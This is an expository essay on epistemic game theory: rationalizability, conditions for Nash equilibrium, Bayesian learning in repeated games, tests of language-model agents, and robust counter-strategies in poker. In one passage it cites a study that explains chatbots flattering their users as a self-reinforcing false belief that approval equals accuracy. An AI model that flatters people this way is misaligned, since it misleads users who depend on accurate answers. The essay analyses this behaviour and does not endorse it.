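
### Beliefs that link the others' choices

With three or more players, the answer also depends on whether a player may believe that the others' choices are correlated. Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) give an example in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, retold here as a bet. Ann and Bob will each drive north or south, and Carol can bet that Ann goes north, that Ann goes south, or that Ann and Bob go the same way. The first two bets pay 1 if correct, and the third pays 0.7. If Carol makes the third bet, Ann and Bob get 2 each for going the same way and nothing otherwise. If she makes either of the other bets, each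 of them gets 1 for going north and nothing for going south.

Suppose Carol is sure that Ann and Bob will go the same way, and thinks north and south equally likely. The same-way bet is then worth 0.7 to her and each of the others 0.5. But if she has to treat the two choices as independent, the same-way bet is never her best option. The chance that Bob matches Ann is then at most the chance that Ann goes in her likelier direction, so a bet on that direction is worth more. Once the same-way bet is ruled out, north strictly dominates south for both drivers, and Carol bets that Ann will go north. If Carol may believe that the choices are correlated, no option can be ruled out. She might make the same-way bet while Ann goes north and Bob goes south, and all three would get nothing.

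Bernheim ruled out correlated beliefs, arguing that choices made separately cannot affect each other. Brandenburger and Dekel think his restriction suits a laboratory, where the players sit in separate rooms and the experimenter describes the whole game. They prefer to allow correlation when players may be responding to shared signals that the description of the game leaves out. This seems right for most situations outside a laboratory. Carol can think that Ann and Bob listened to the same weather forecast without thinking that either influences the other. The elimination procedure with strict dominance corresponds to the version that allows correlation, while Bernheim's version can eliminate more strategies. With two players, the versions are equivalent.

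Brandenburger and Dekel also prove that correlated rationalizability is equivalent to a kind of equilibrium. In that sense, common knowledge of rationality does imply equilibrium play. But players in this equilibrium can have different priors, so their beliefs need not agree with one another or with the facts.

### What it takes to reach Nash equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, show that if every player is rational and knows what the others have chosen, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. A player knows something, in their sense, if she gives it probability 1. The result follows almost directly from the definition of Nash equilibrium, but players who choose simultaneously rarely have that knowledge.

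When two players cannot see each other's choices, their beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if both know the payoffs, each knows that the other is rational, and each knows what the other believes. Suppose Ann thinks Bob might choose Hare. She knows that he is rational and what he expects her to do, so Hare must be a best response to what he expects. The same argument applies to every action that either player thinks the other might choose.

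In the mismatched stag hunt, Ann and Bob satisfy the first two conditions but not the third. If Ann knew that Bob expected her to choose Hare, she would know that he would choose Hare, and she would not choose Stag. The theorem doesn't need common knowledge of anything, which surprised many game theorists. But the third condition is demanding, because Ann is trying to work out what Bob will do, and the theorem helps only if she already knows what he thinks.

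Even then, the hunters' actions may not form an equilibrium, although their beliefs do. Suppose each hunter gives probability 3/4 to the other choosing Stag, and each knows the other's belief. These beliefs correspond to the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium. Both hunters are indifferent between Stag and Hare, so Ann can rationally choose Stag while Bob rationally chooses Hare, and they again get 0 and 3.

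With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger need the stronger assumptions that the players have a common prior and that their beliefs are common knowledge. In one of their examples, the players lack a common prior. Rowena and Colin each show heads or tails. She wins if the coins match and he wins if they differ, and each thinks the other equally likely to show either side. A third player, Matt, can take 2 for certain or a gamble that pays 3 if the coins match. Matt agrees that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but he gives probability 3/4 to a match, so the gamble is worth 2.25 to him and he takes it. In equilibrium the coins would match only half the time, and the gamble would be worth 1.5. The players are therefore not in equilibrium, even though their rationality and beliefs are common knowledge.

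Aumann and Brandenburger use further examples to show that none of their conditions can be dropped or weakened much. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players might also reach an equilibrium by accident. A later survey, *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, finds this kind of justification for Nash equilibrium unsatisfactory, partly because of doubts about the common prior.

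### The Traveler's Dilemma

In other games, reasoning from rationality leaves only one answer, and it can be bad. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, illustrate this with a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, a game the economist Kaushik Basu described in 1994. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses the quality of its part, from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent's payoff is the lower of the two qualities, plus 4 if its own quality is lower or 2 if the two are equal.

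The table gives one agent's payoff for each pair of qualities the two agents might choose. The last row is a mixed strategy that chooses 6 with probability 0.94 and each lower quality with probability 0.01.

| Own quality | Other: 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
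| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Mixture | 9.79 | 7.91 | 5.07 | 4.08 | 3.08 | 2.07 | 1.05 | 0.02 |

Choosing 6 gives a higher payoff than choosing 7 if the other agent chooses 6 or 7, and the same payoff if it chooses 5 or less. So 6 only weakly dominates 7, and Asheim and Dufwenberg point out that a weakly dominated strategy can still be rationalizable. The mixture also puts a small weight on each lower quality, which raises its payoff slightly above that of 7 when the other agent chooses 5 or less. The mixture therefore has a higher payoff than 7 whatever the other agent chooses, so it strictly dominates 7 and no belief makes 7 a best response.

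Once 7 is removed, the same argument removes 6, because a mixture mostly on 5, with a little weight on every quality below 5, does better than 6 against every remaining quality. The argument then removes 5, 4, 3 and 2 in turn. When only 1 and 0 are left, 0 strictly dominates 1 without mixing, because it gets 4 instead of 3 against 1, and 2 instead of 0 against 0. The only rationalizable strategy is therefore 0. If both agents choose it, each gets 2, whereas each would get 9 if both chose 7.

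Reaching 0 takes seven rounds. In the first, an agent needs only to be rational to reject 7. To reject 6 in the second, it must also believe that the other agent is rational. Each later round adds another level of belief, so an agent that settles on 0 relies on six levels.

An agent could defend 5 by expecting 6, and 6 by expecting 7, but it cannot defend 7, so the chain breaks. In a game that Bernheim credits to the economist Mark Machina, the chain never breaks. Two players each name a positive whole number, and the lower number wins. The sensible choice is obviously 1, yet every number is rationalizable, because a player can always defend a number by expecting the other to name the next number up.

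### The cost of overrating the other agent

Suppose one agent goes through all seven rounds because it believes the other is rational, and so chooses 0. The other doesn't reason this way and chooses 7. The first agent gets 4, when it would have got 10 by choosing 6.

Unlike Ann, who expected more from Stag than she got, this agent expected a payoff of 2 from choosing 0 and got 4. It chose badly because its belief implied that choosing 6 would earn nothing. An agent that checks its beliefs only after a disappointing result would miss this mistake.

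A little doubt can also change the best choice. Let *r* be the probability that the other agent chooses 7, and suppose it otherwise chooses 0. The expected payoff is 2 + 2*r* from choosing 0 and 10*r* from choosing 6, so 6 is better whenever *r* is above 1/4. An agent that is 70 per cent sure the other has reasoned all the way down to 0 therefore still does better by choosing 6. How far people actually follow such reasoning is an empirical question.

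### Wrong beliefs and poor games

Some of the bad results above come from wrong beliefs, and others come from the game itself, which can leave agents badly off even when their beliefs are correct. To tell them apart, one can ask whether an agent would change its choice if it learned what the other was going to do.

| Situation | Believed payoff | Actual payoff | Would knowing the other's choice help? |
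|---|---|---|---|
| Ann chooses Stag, Bob chooses Hare | 4 for Ann | 0 for Ann | Yes, she would choose Hare and get 3 |
| One agent chooses 0, the other 7 | 2 for the first | 4 for the first | Yes, it would choose 6 and get 10 |
| Both agents choose 0 | 2 each | 2 each | No |
| Both hunters choose Hare | 3 each | 3 each | No, though a better equilibrium exists |

When both agents choose 0, each predicts the other correctly and chooses the best reply. Their believed and actual payoffs are equal, so neither agent has suffered a Goodhart effect. The people who rely on the service have suffered something like one, because they care about its quality and each agent's payoff is always within 4 of that quality, yet they get the worst service. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that allowing more levels of quality can bring payoff and quality as close to a perfect match as one likes, and the only equilibrium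 is still the worst service. The faulty proxy here is the payoff that the designers gave each agent, and the agents' beliefs play no part in the failure.

Correcting wrong beliefs can even make agents worse off. Suppose each agent chooses 6 because it expects the other to choose 7. Both are wrong, and each gets 8 instead of the 10 it expected. But if both knew exactly what the other would do, they would choose 0 and get only 2 each. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms that consider only the learner's own payoff would also end up choosing 0.

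If the game is poor, the remedy is therefore to change it. The best-known change is to repeat the game, so that an agent that undercuts its partner in one round loses the partner's cooperation in later rounds. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn, however, that repeated games usually have a vast number of equilibria. Each agent then has to guess which equilibrium the other has in mind, and wrong beliefs can again do damage.

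### Why equilibrium may still be the right prediction

Defenders of Nash equilibrium can accept all of this about rationality and still expect people to play equilibria, because people usually have more to go on than each other's rationality. They may have talked beforehand. Brandenburger and Dekel say that probably the most common way to think of a Nash equilibrium is as a self-enforcing agreement. If Ann and Bob agree to hunt the stag, neither gains by breaking the agreement as long as the other keeps it. If they had agreed on anything other than an equilibrium, at least one of them would have had a reason to break it.

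Conventions and experience can have the same effect without any discussion. Where people drive on the right, a driver doesn't need to work out what the oncoming driver believes. Aumann and Brandenburger also suggest how a player might come to know another's belief, as their theorem requires. A woman buying a car may know that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and what those statistics are, so she knows what he expects of her. Aumann and Brandenburger say they don't want to make too much of this story, but it describes many markets in which the same kinds of people meet repeatedly.

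Equilibrium is also more useful for predicting behaviour. Bernheim admits that the large number of rationalizable strategies is a severe problem here. In the stag hunt, his theory allows every outcome.

Bernheim accepts much of the argument from agreement. If players have agreed on an equilibrium, he thinks they could depart from it but probably would not. He is more doubtful about conventions, because they work only if everyone recognises the same one. He uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two people have to meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two natives would generally go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists to the Empire State Building. If a native has to meet a tourist, and each knows the other's habit, neither place stands out. A similar problem arises when a game has several equilibria. A player who deals with two others may suspect that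 they expect different equilibria, and her best response may then belong to neither.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Bernheim's claim is about what follows from rationality, while his opponents' claim is about what usually happens among people with a shared history. With such a history, equilibrium is a reasonable prediction, though it may be one in which everyone hunts hares. When strangers meet once, or when agents come from groups with different habits, the argument from convention gives little reason to expect equilibrium, and Ann has no better reason to expect Stag than Bob has to expect Hare.

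## The case that agents can learn correct beliefs

Two hunters who meet once may know little about each other except that both are rational. If they hunt together every day for years, each can watch what the other does and revise her beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that in an infinitely repeated game, under one condition on the players' priors, the players' forecasts of one another become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. Each player must know her own payoffs, but she doesn't have to know the others' payoffs or beliefs, or share a prior with them. This is the strongest argument for trusting an agent that optimises against its beliefs, because its mistakes give it the evidence to correct those beliefs.

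### A grain of truth

In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that covers every round, such as "hunt stag every day" or "hunt whatever Ann hunted yesterday". Ann's prior assigns probabilities to rules Bob might follow. It contains a "grain of truth" if it gives positive probability, however small, to the rule Bob actually follows.

Suppose Bob hunts stag every day because he expects Ann to start hunting stag too. Ann initially assigns probability 0.99 to his choosing by coin toss each morning and 0.01 to his always choosing Stag. He is twice as likely to hunt stag on a given day if he always chooses Stag than if he tosses a coin, so each day he does so doubles the odds she gives to "always Stag". After six days, her forecast that he will choose Stag tomorrow is 0.70. After seven it is 0.78, which is above her threshold of 3/4, so she joins him. If she had initially given "always Stag" a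 probability of zero, her forecast would have stayed at 0.5 forever.

The general argument has four steps:

1. A rule that keeps making different forecasts from Bob's actual rule keeps losing probability relative to it, because the actual rule fits the record better on average.
2. The rules that keep a substantial share of Ann's belief therefore come to agree with the actual rule about what will happen next, and so does her overall forecast.
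3. Once her forecast is nearly right, her best response to it is nearly a best response to what Bob really does, by the total variation bound.
4. If Bob learns in the same way, the course of play comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy.

Ann's total error while she learns is also bounded. Let *w* be the prior probability she gives to Bob's actual rule, and let *d* be the total variation distance between her forecast and the truth on a given day. A standard calculation from information theory shows that the expected sum of *d*² over all days of the game is at most ½ ln(1/*w*). When *w* is 0.01, this is about 2.3, so Ann can expect at most about 14 days on which her forecast is wrong by 0.4 or more, even if the game never ends.

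Ann has to learn a single fixed rule, even though Bob is learning too and changes his behaviour as he learns. Kang gives the standard argument for this. Bob's prior, the way he updates it and the way he chooses are all fixed at the start, and together they determine what he will do after any history.

Learning of this kind can also catch an error that past records would not reveal. For example, the shop owner whose rival matched her price cut needs only one cut to learn the rival's rule, provided her prior gives some probability to "match any cut". She loses a week's extra profit and then forecasts correctly.

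Even so, players who learn to forecast each other may not end up in a good equilibrium. If Ann and Bob each start by expecting the other to hunt hares, they may both hunt hares every day, and their forecasts will be correct.

### When acting on a forecast makes it wrong

The economist John Nachbar (1997, 2005) questioned whether players who optimise can have priors that meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the players are Bayesian. In their example, a version of matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin, and Ann wins if the sides match. She gets an ice cream cone if both show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. If the sides differ, Bob wins a coke or a bag of chips, depending on who showed heads. Neither player knows how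 much the other values the prizes.

Suppose both players forecast well and care only about today's result. If Ann is certain to show tails, Bob forecasts this and shows heads. But Ann would show tails only if she expected Bob to show tails, so her forecast was bad. The same problem arises for any pair of certain choices, so at least one player has to randomise if both forecasts are to be good.

A strictly rational player randomises only when two options have exactly the same expected payoff. If Bob forecasts that Ann will show heads with probability 0.127, his values for the prizes have to satisfy this equation exactly:

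0.127 × (buying a cone) + 0.873 × (eating chips) = 0.127 × (drinking a coke) + 0.873 × (buying a milkshake)

Foster and Young assume that each player's values are drawn at random from a continuous range, once, before the game begins. On any day, only finitely many histories are possible, so Bob could hold only finitely many forecasts. The probability that his values make him exactly indifferent between his actions under any of these forecasts is zero. So almost certainly, neither player randomises, and at least one of them forecasts badly every day.

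The economist James Jordan used an argument of this kind in 1993 for players who ignore the future. Foster and Young's theorem also covers players who plan ahead, and it holds for any method of learning from observed actions. It applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. If the players are even slightly uncertain about each other's payoffs, then with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other's behavior, and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium.

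In *fictitious play*, each player uses the other's past frequencies of play as a forecast and plays the best response to it. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies then approach those of the equilibrium. An outside observer who counted heads and tails over many years would see what looked like equilibrium, and could easily miss that the players were still making bad forecasts.

Foster and Young attribute the failure to a feedback loop. When a player acts on a forecast, her opponent learns something from her action and may change his behaviour, making the forecast wrong. This is close to a pure case of Goodhart's law, because the pattern in the opponent's behaviour disappears when the player acts on it. Further learning does not help, since the opponent can react to whatever she has learned.

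Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds, but in these games the players' priors lack a grain of truth. Foster and Young illustrate Nachbar's criticism with players who each think the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Suppose Ann starts by treating every such probability as equally likely, then sees Bob show heads on six days out of ten. Her forecast for heads is 7/12, so in ordinary matching pennies, with equal prizes, she shows heads for certain. Bob reasons the same way, so he also thinks he faces something like a coin toss, even though her choice is already settled. Each player's prior leaves out the best-response rule that the other follows.

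Ann could widen her prior to include rules like Bob's. But her best response to the wider prior is a more complicated rule, which Bob's prior then has to cover. According to Foster and Young, Nachbar argued that in games like this it is hard to find any plausible family of beliefs that contains the players' own best responses.

Thomas Norman, in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022), found a way round much of the difficulty. As Kang explains, Nachbar's contradiction arises when players have to learn and respond perfectly after every history, including histories that never occur. Norman requires this only along the path that play actually takes. The impossibility then survives only in a class called MM\* games. To see whether a game belongs to it, compare two payoffs for each player:

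- the most she can get by committing openly to a single action, if the other player makes the best reply to it and breaks any ties against her
- the lowest payoff the other player can hold her to when she makes the best reply to him

A game is MM\* if the first payoff is lower than the second for every player. In matching pennies with a payoff of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a player who commits to heads gets −1, but nobody can hold her below 0 if she replies well. The same is true of her opponent, so the game is MM\*. In the stag hunt, a hunter who commits to Stag gets 4, because the other's best reply is also Stag. Nobody can hold her below 3, because she can always hunt hares. The stag hunt is therefore not MM\*, and this obstacle to learning doesn't apply. Broadly, the obstacle arises only in games where every player does worse by being predictable.

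Foster and Young's argument also depends on strict rationality. A player who accepts a nearly best response can randomise whenever two actions are close in value, even if they are not exactly equal.

### Supplying the grain of truth

Even if players cannot easily find priors that include each other's rules, a theorist might be able to construct them. In 2009, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter posed this as the *grain of truth problem*, which is to find a large class of strategies that contains the Bayesian agents whose priors cover that class.

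Small classes with a grain of truth are easy to find. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting today but both do better if both cooperate. The class contains every rule of the form "cooperate until day *t* or until the other defects, then defect for good", and the same rule with no final day. An agent that is unsure which of these rules the other follows does best to cooperate until defection seems close, and then to defect. This strategy is itself in the class, so every such agent has a grain of truth. Two of these agents either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

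The obvious larger class is every strategy that a computer program could carry out. But in general, no program could carry out the strategy of an agent that considers them all and responds perfectly, so that agent falls outside the class. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solve this problem with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a randomised program is likely to do, even when the program can consult the oracle too. If a program asks the oracle to predict the program's own output and then does the opposite, any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random and the program's output is random too. An agent with access to the oracle can hold beliefs about all the other programs that use it and still belong to the same class.

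Their main result concerns agents that use *Thompson sampling*. Such an agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current belief, acts for a time as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. If all the agents do this over the class that the oracle defines, they converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium for every ε above zero. The agents need Thompson sampling because ordinary Bayesian learning is not always enough. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) shows that ordinary Bayesian agents do not always learn to act optimally in an unknown environment, since they may never try the action that would show them their mistake.

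*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the results. In repeated games whose rules the players know, ordinary Bayesian players with beliefs over this kind of class converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, as Kalai and Lehrer described. Mixed equilibria can arise even though nothing requires these players to randomise. For unknown games, the paper again uses Thompson sampling.

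These results concern what is possible in principle. The strategies are "limit-computable", meaning a program can approximate them by endlessly revising its answers but cannot determine when an answer is final. The agents also start with a great deal in common, since one oracle defines the class that all their priors cover. Agents that disagree about priors before play would not have that advantage.

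### Kang's tests with language models

Kang tries to show that something like this already works for AI agents that shop and sell on online platforms. Language models do not reliably choose the action with the highest expected payoff, and their choices look more like random draws. Kang therefore models each agent as drawing one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy from its current belief and playing a best response to that hypothesis.

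An agent that responds to a single hypothesis drawn from its belief can get a lower payoff than one that responds to the whole belief. Kang shows that, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. This bound is 0.18 when two hypotheses have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and about 0.02 when they have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. The loss approaches zero as evidence concentrates the agent's belief on one hypothesis.

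The theorem for these agents makes three main assumptions:

- The game is not MM\*.
- Each agent considers a finite menu of strategies for its opponents, and the strategies they really follow are on it.
- As play goes on, each agent's belief concentrates on the true strategies, or on others that would lead it to the same decisions.

With probability 1, the rest of play is then, from some point onwards, within ε of what some ε-Nash equilibrium would produce. The measure of closeness gives more weight to the near future. Kang also proves a weaker result for agents that only predict the opponent's next move and reply to it. These agents reach an equilibrium of the single-round game, but the result doesn't establish that they can sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards and punishments.

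Kang tested three procedures on Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model. In the *base* procedure, the model chose an action directly, with its reasoning switched off. In *predict-then-act*, it first predicted the opponent's next move. In *sample-and-plan*, it picked a label for the opponent's strategy from a menu, and the procedure then simulated several plans against that strategy and chose the best.

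The five games were the prisoner's dilemma, a coordination game whose players prefer different meeting points, a game between two firms that run promotions, one between a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and one between a seller and a buyer who cannot check quality before buying. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds, and from then on the game had a 0.75 probability of continuing after each round. Kang made 20 runs for each combination and scored rounds 190 to 200. One score counted any action pair that fitted either a single-round equilibrium or a cooperative one. The other counted only one cooperative pattern described in the prompt.

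| Score, as a range over the five games | Base | Predict-then-act | Sample-and-plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium, payoffs known | 0% in the seller's game, 100% in the rest | 100% | 100% |
| Described cooperative pattern, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium, payoffs learned from noisy results | 69.1–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| Described cooperative pattern, payoffs learned | 0–10% | 0–15% | 72.7–79.1% |

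The first score is easy to satisfy. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both count, which is two of the four possible outcomes. The second is harder to satisfy, and the procedures differ greatly on it. Part of that difference follows from the payoffs. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 0 instead of −5 against a defector, so an agent that looks only one round ahead should defect whatever it predicts the other agent will do.

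The sample-and-plan results show that a language model with a planning procedure can keep to a pattern whose rewards come later. They are weaker evidence that agents can learn correct beliefs about one another. In the cooperative tests, the prompt described the pattern and told the agent to expect its opponent to follow it. Kang calls this a test of whether the model can carry out a plan "once favorable beliefs are supplied". The menus of strategies were also short, and every strategy on them was deterministic, so a single unexpected action could rule out a strategy.

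Every match also paired two fresh copies of the same model, using the same procedure and menu. Each copy was told to expect cooperation from a partner that had received matching instructions, so the expectation was very likely to be right. Kang's theorem doesn't require identical agents, but it requires each agent's menu to include the other's actual strategy. Two companies that build their agents separately have no obvious way to ensure this. If the opponent's strategy is missing from the menu, a sample-and-plan agent can only choose among wrong labels, and the theorem no longer applies. A test of the claim about independent agents would pair different models with different menus and leave some opponents' strategies off the menus.

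### Mistakes that are never tested

The learning theorems guarantee accurate forecasts only along the path that play takes. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine defined a self-confirming equilibrium as one in which every player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything she observes. Her beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if she acted differently.

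Suppose Ann has a boat. Each morning she can fish alone, which gives her 1, or lend the boat to Bob, who is better at fishing. If he shares the catch, each gets 3. If he keeps it all, she gets 0 and he gets 2, because he dislikes cheating a neighbour. Bob would share, but Ann doesn't know his payoffs and thinks the probability that he would is only 0.2. She therefore expects 0.6 from lending the boat, so she fishes alone. Each day she gets the 1 she expected, which is 2 less than she would get by lending him the boat, and nothing she sees contradicts her belief about Bob.

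Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion holds here, but it doesn't help Ann. Play is the same as in a Nash equilibrium where Bob really would keep the catch and Ann is right not to lend him the boat. The two situations differ only in what Bob would do if Ann lent him the boat, which she never does.

Ann might find it worthwhile to test her belief. Suppose she thinks Bob either always shares or never does, with a 0.2 chance that he always shares. If she lends him the boat once, she loses 0.4 on average, since she gives up 1 for an expected 0.6. But if he shares, she can be 2 better off on every later day, which adds an expected 0.4 for each of those days. The test is therefore worthwhile if she expects to fish for more than one further day. If her probability that he shares is 0.02, she loses 0.94 on average and gains only 0.04 for each later day, so she would need to expect at least 24 more days. Mistaken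 beliefs last longest when people are pessimistic or impatient, or when testing the belief involves a large loss.

Thompson sampling makes an agent try things out without this calculation. With a belief of 0.2, Ann would act on about one day in five as if Bob shared, and would soon learn that he does. But she would also lend her boat to many people who keep the catch.

A learner can also get stuck when no other agent is involved. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, model a single AI system that acts in an unchanging environment and considers only false hypotheses about it. The system comes to favour whichever hypothesis best fits its data, but its own actions determine what data it gets. A harmful action can therefore produce data that supports the hypothesis that led the system to take it. They use the model to explain why chatbots flatter their users, attributing the error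 to the hypothesis that approval and accuracy are the same thing. In their model, the behaviour may settle down or cycle.

### Mistakes that pay

Ann would be better off knowing the truth about Bob. In other cases, an agent gains from a false belief because of how others respond to it. In *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* (2020), Yuval Heller and Eyal Winter study players whose beliefs about each other are systematically distorted. In their equilibrium, each player best-responds to her distorted belief, and neither would do better with a different distortion, given the other player's distortion.

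In Bernheim's example with two firms, each unit costs 10 and sells for 22 minus total output. With correct beliefs, each firm produces 4 and earns 16. If the first firm's managers are instead convinced, whatever happens, that the second firm will produce nothing, they produce 6 and expect to earn 36. The second firm forecasts this correctly, and its best response is to produce 3. The price is then 13, so the first firm earns 18 and the second earns 9.

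The first firm's forecast is wrong every year and its profit is half what it expects, yet it earns 2 more than it would with correct beliefs. No other distortion would earn it more against a competitor that responds accurately. The second firm cannot gain from a distortion either, because its output of 3 is already the best reply to the first firm's output of 6. The two firms therefore satisfy Heller and Winter's conditions.

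If the first firm's managers began to learn from the record, they would see that the second firm produces 3 and cut their own output to 4.5. The second firm would then expand, and after further adjustments both would return to 4. Learning would make the managers' forecasts accurate but reduce their profit, so an owner who kept the most profitable managers would keep the deluded ones.

The advantage depends on the competitor cutting its output. If each firm were convinced that the other would produce nothing, both would produce 6, the price would fall to 10, and neither would earn anything. Before play begins, a firm can't tell from its own belief which situation it is in.

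### Encounters that leave no time to learn

The convergence results all concern the long run, and none gives a time by which an agent's forecasts will be good. The scores in Kang's tests come from the end of a 200-round run. An agent can wait for its forecasts to improve if it loses only a little in each early round, but not if it could lose everything in one.

An agent whose beliefs contain a grain of truth can still lose heavily, as the example of the swindler who honours a dozen small deals shows. Suppose Ann gives probability 0.99 to her partner's being honest and 0.01 to his being a swindler who will keep exactly twelve deals. As before, she gains her stake if he keeps a deal and loses twice her stake if he breaks it. She stakes 1 on each of the first twelve deals and gains 12 in all. Her probabilities are still 0.99 and 0.01, because he would have kept all twelve deals under either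 hypothesis. The thirteenth deal has an expected payoff of 0.97 per unit staked, so she stakes the maximum of 100 and loses 200 because her partner is the swindler.

Ann's prior included the truth, and she updated it correctly. From then on her forecasts of this partner will be perfect, consistent with the theorem. The limit on her total error also holds. Her forecast on the thirteenth day was wrong by 0.99, which adds about 0.98 to a sum that may be as large as 2.3. The limit applies to how often and how far she is wrong, regardless of what she has at stake that day.

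Two governments facing each other in a crisis, or a family selling its only house, may have no earlier rounds to learn from. Too much is at stake for them to try an action just to see how the other side responds. They can study what happened to others in similar positions, but those cases involved different people, and for the gravest decisions there may be only a few. They therefore have to act on a belief that is little more than a prior, and they find out whether it was right only when the other side responds to their choice.

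## The case for limiting how far one exploits a belief

An agent with little more than a prior to act on can still limit its losses if that prior is wrong. It can accept a lower expected payoff in return for a strategy that does tolerably well whatever the others do. The oldest version of this approach uses no beliefs about the others. Newer methods, mostly from research on computer poker, use a belief about the opponent but cap how much the agent can lose by relying on it.

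### Maximin, regret and exploitability

A *maximin* strategy is one with the highest worst-case payoff. In the stag hunt, Hare always gives Ann 3 and Stag can give her 0, so Hare is her maximin choice regardless of what she believes about Bob.

*Regret* is the difference between what a player gets and the most she could have got, given what the other player did. If Ann chooses Hare and Bob chooses Stag, her regret is 1. If she chooses Stag and Bob chooses Hare, it is 3. The *minimax regret* rule picks the strategy whose largest possible regret is smallest, which is again Hare. This rule can disagree with the rule that picks the strategy with the best worst case. If a shared stag were worth 100 and a hare only 1, Hare would still have the better worst case, but minimax regret would favour Stag, because the largest possible regret would be 99 for Hare and only 1 for Stag.

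The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much less it earns against the opponent's best reply than the safest strategy guarantees. It is most useful in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so the best reply to Ann's strategy is also the reply that gives her the lowest payoff. In these games, her safest strategies, called maximin strategies, are the same as her Nash equilibrium strategies, and the payoff they guarantee is the *value* of the game.

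### A worked example: rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If Ann plays each action a third of the time, she averages 0 against anything Bob does, so her exploitability is zero. Now suppose she believes Bob plays Rock half the time and Paper and Scissors a quarter of the time each. Her best response is Paper, with an expected payoff of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. But if Bob always plays Scissors, she loses 1 every round.

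Ann could compromise by playing Paper with probability *w* and the even mix otherwise. She then expects to gain 0.25*w* if Bob fits her belief and to lose *w* if he plays the best reply to her strategy. The loss is four times the gain, however small *w* is. If Bob must do one or the other, Ann expects a net gain only when she is more than 80 per cent sure of her belief, and in that case she would expect to gain more by always playing Paper.

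Ann can improve the trade-off between gain and risk by choosing what to mix with Paper. She should drop Scissors first because it loses to Rock, the action she thinks most likely. Rock is worth keeping because it beats Scissors, the action that beats Paper.

| Ann's strategy | Expected payoff if her belief is right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Even mix | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with weight 1/3, even mix otherwise | 0.08 | −0.33 |
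| Rock 1/3, Paper 2/3 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Always Paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The mix of Rock and Paper gets two-thirds of the possible gain with a third of the possible loss. Switching from this mix to pure Paper adds only 0.08 to the expected gain but 0.67 to the possible loss.

### Restricted Nash response

In poker, nobody can find such a mix by inspection. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, described an algorithm that does it, called the *restricted Nash response*:

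1. Build a model of how the opponent plays.
2. Define a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability *p* and can play as it likes otherwise.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of the modified game, and play one's own part in it.

The result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0 and a best response to the model when *p* is 1. In the rock-paper-scissors example, any *p* below 2/3 gives the even mix, a *p* between 2/3 and 8/9 gives the mix of Rock and Paper, and a higher *p* gives pure Paper. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy does better against the model than the resulting one without being more exploitable.

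They tested the algorithm on two-player limit Texas Hold'em. For each of seven poker programs, they recorded typically five million hands, built a model from how often the program took each action, and computed a plain best response to that model in a simplified version of the game. They played these responses against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program, then did the same with restricted responses, setting *p* so that each had an exploitability of about 100. This figure and the results below are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who folds every hand loses 750.

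| Strategy | Against its intended opponent | Worst result against the others | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | −129 |
| Restricted response to PsOpti4 | 85 | −23 | 43 |
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
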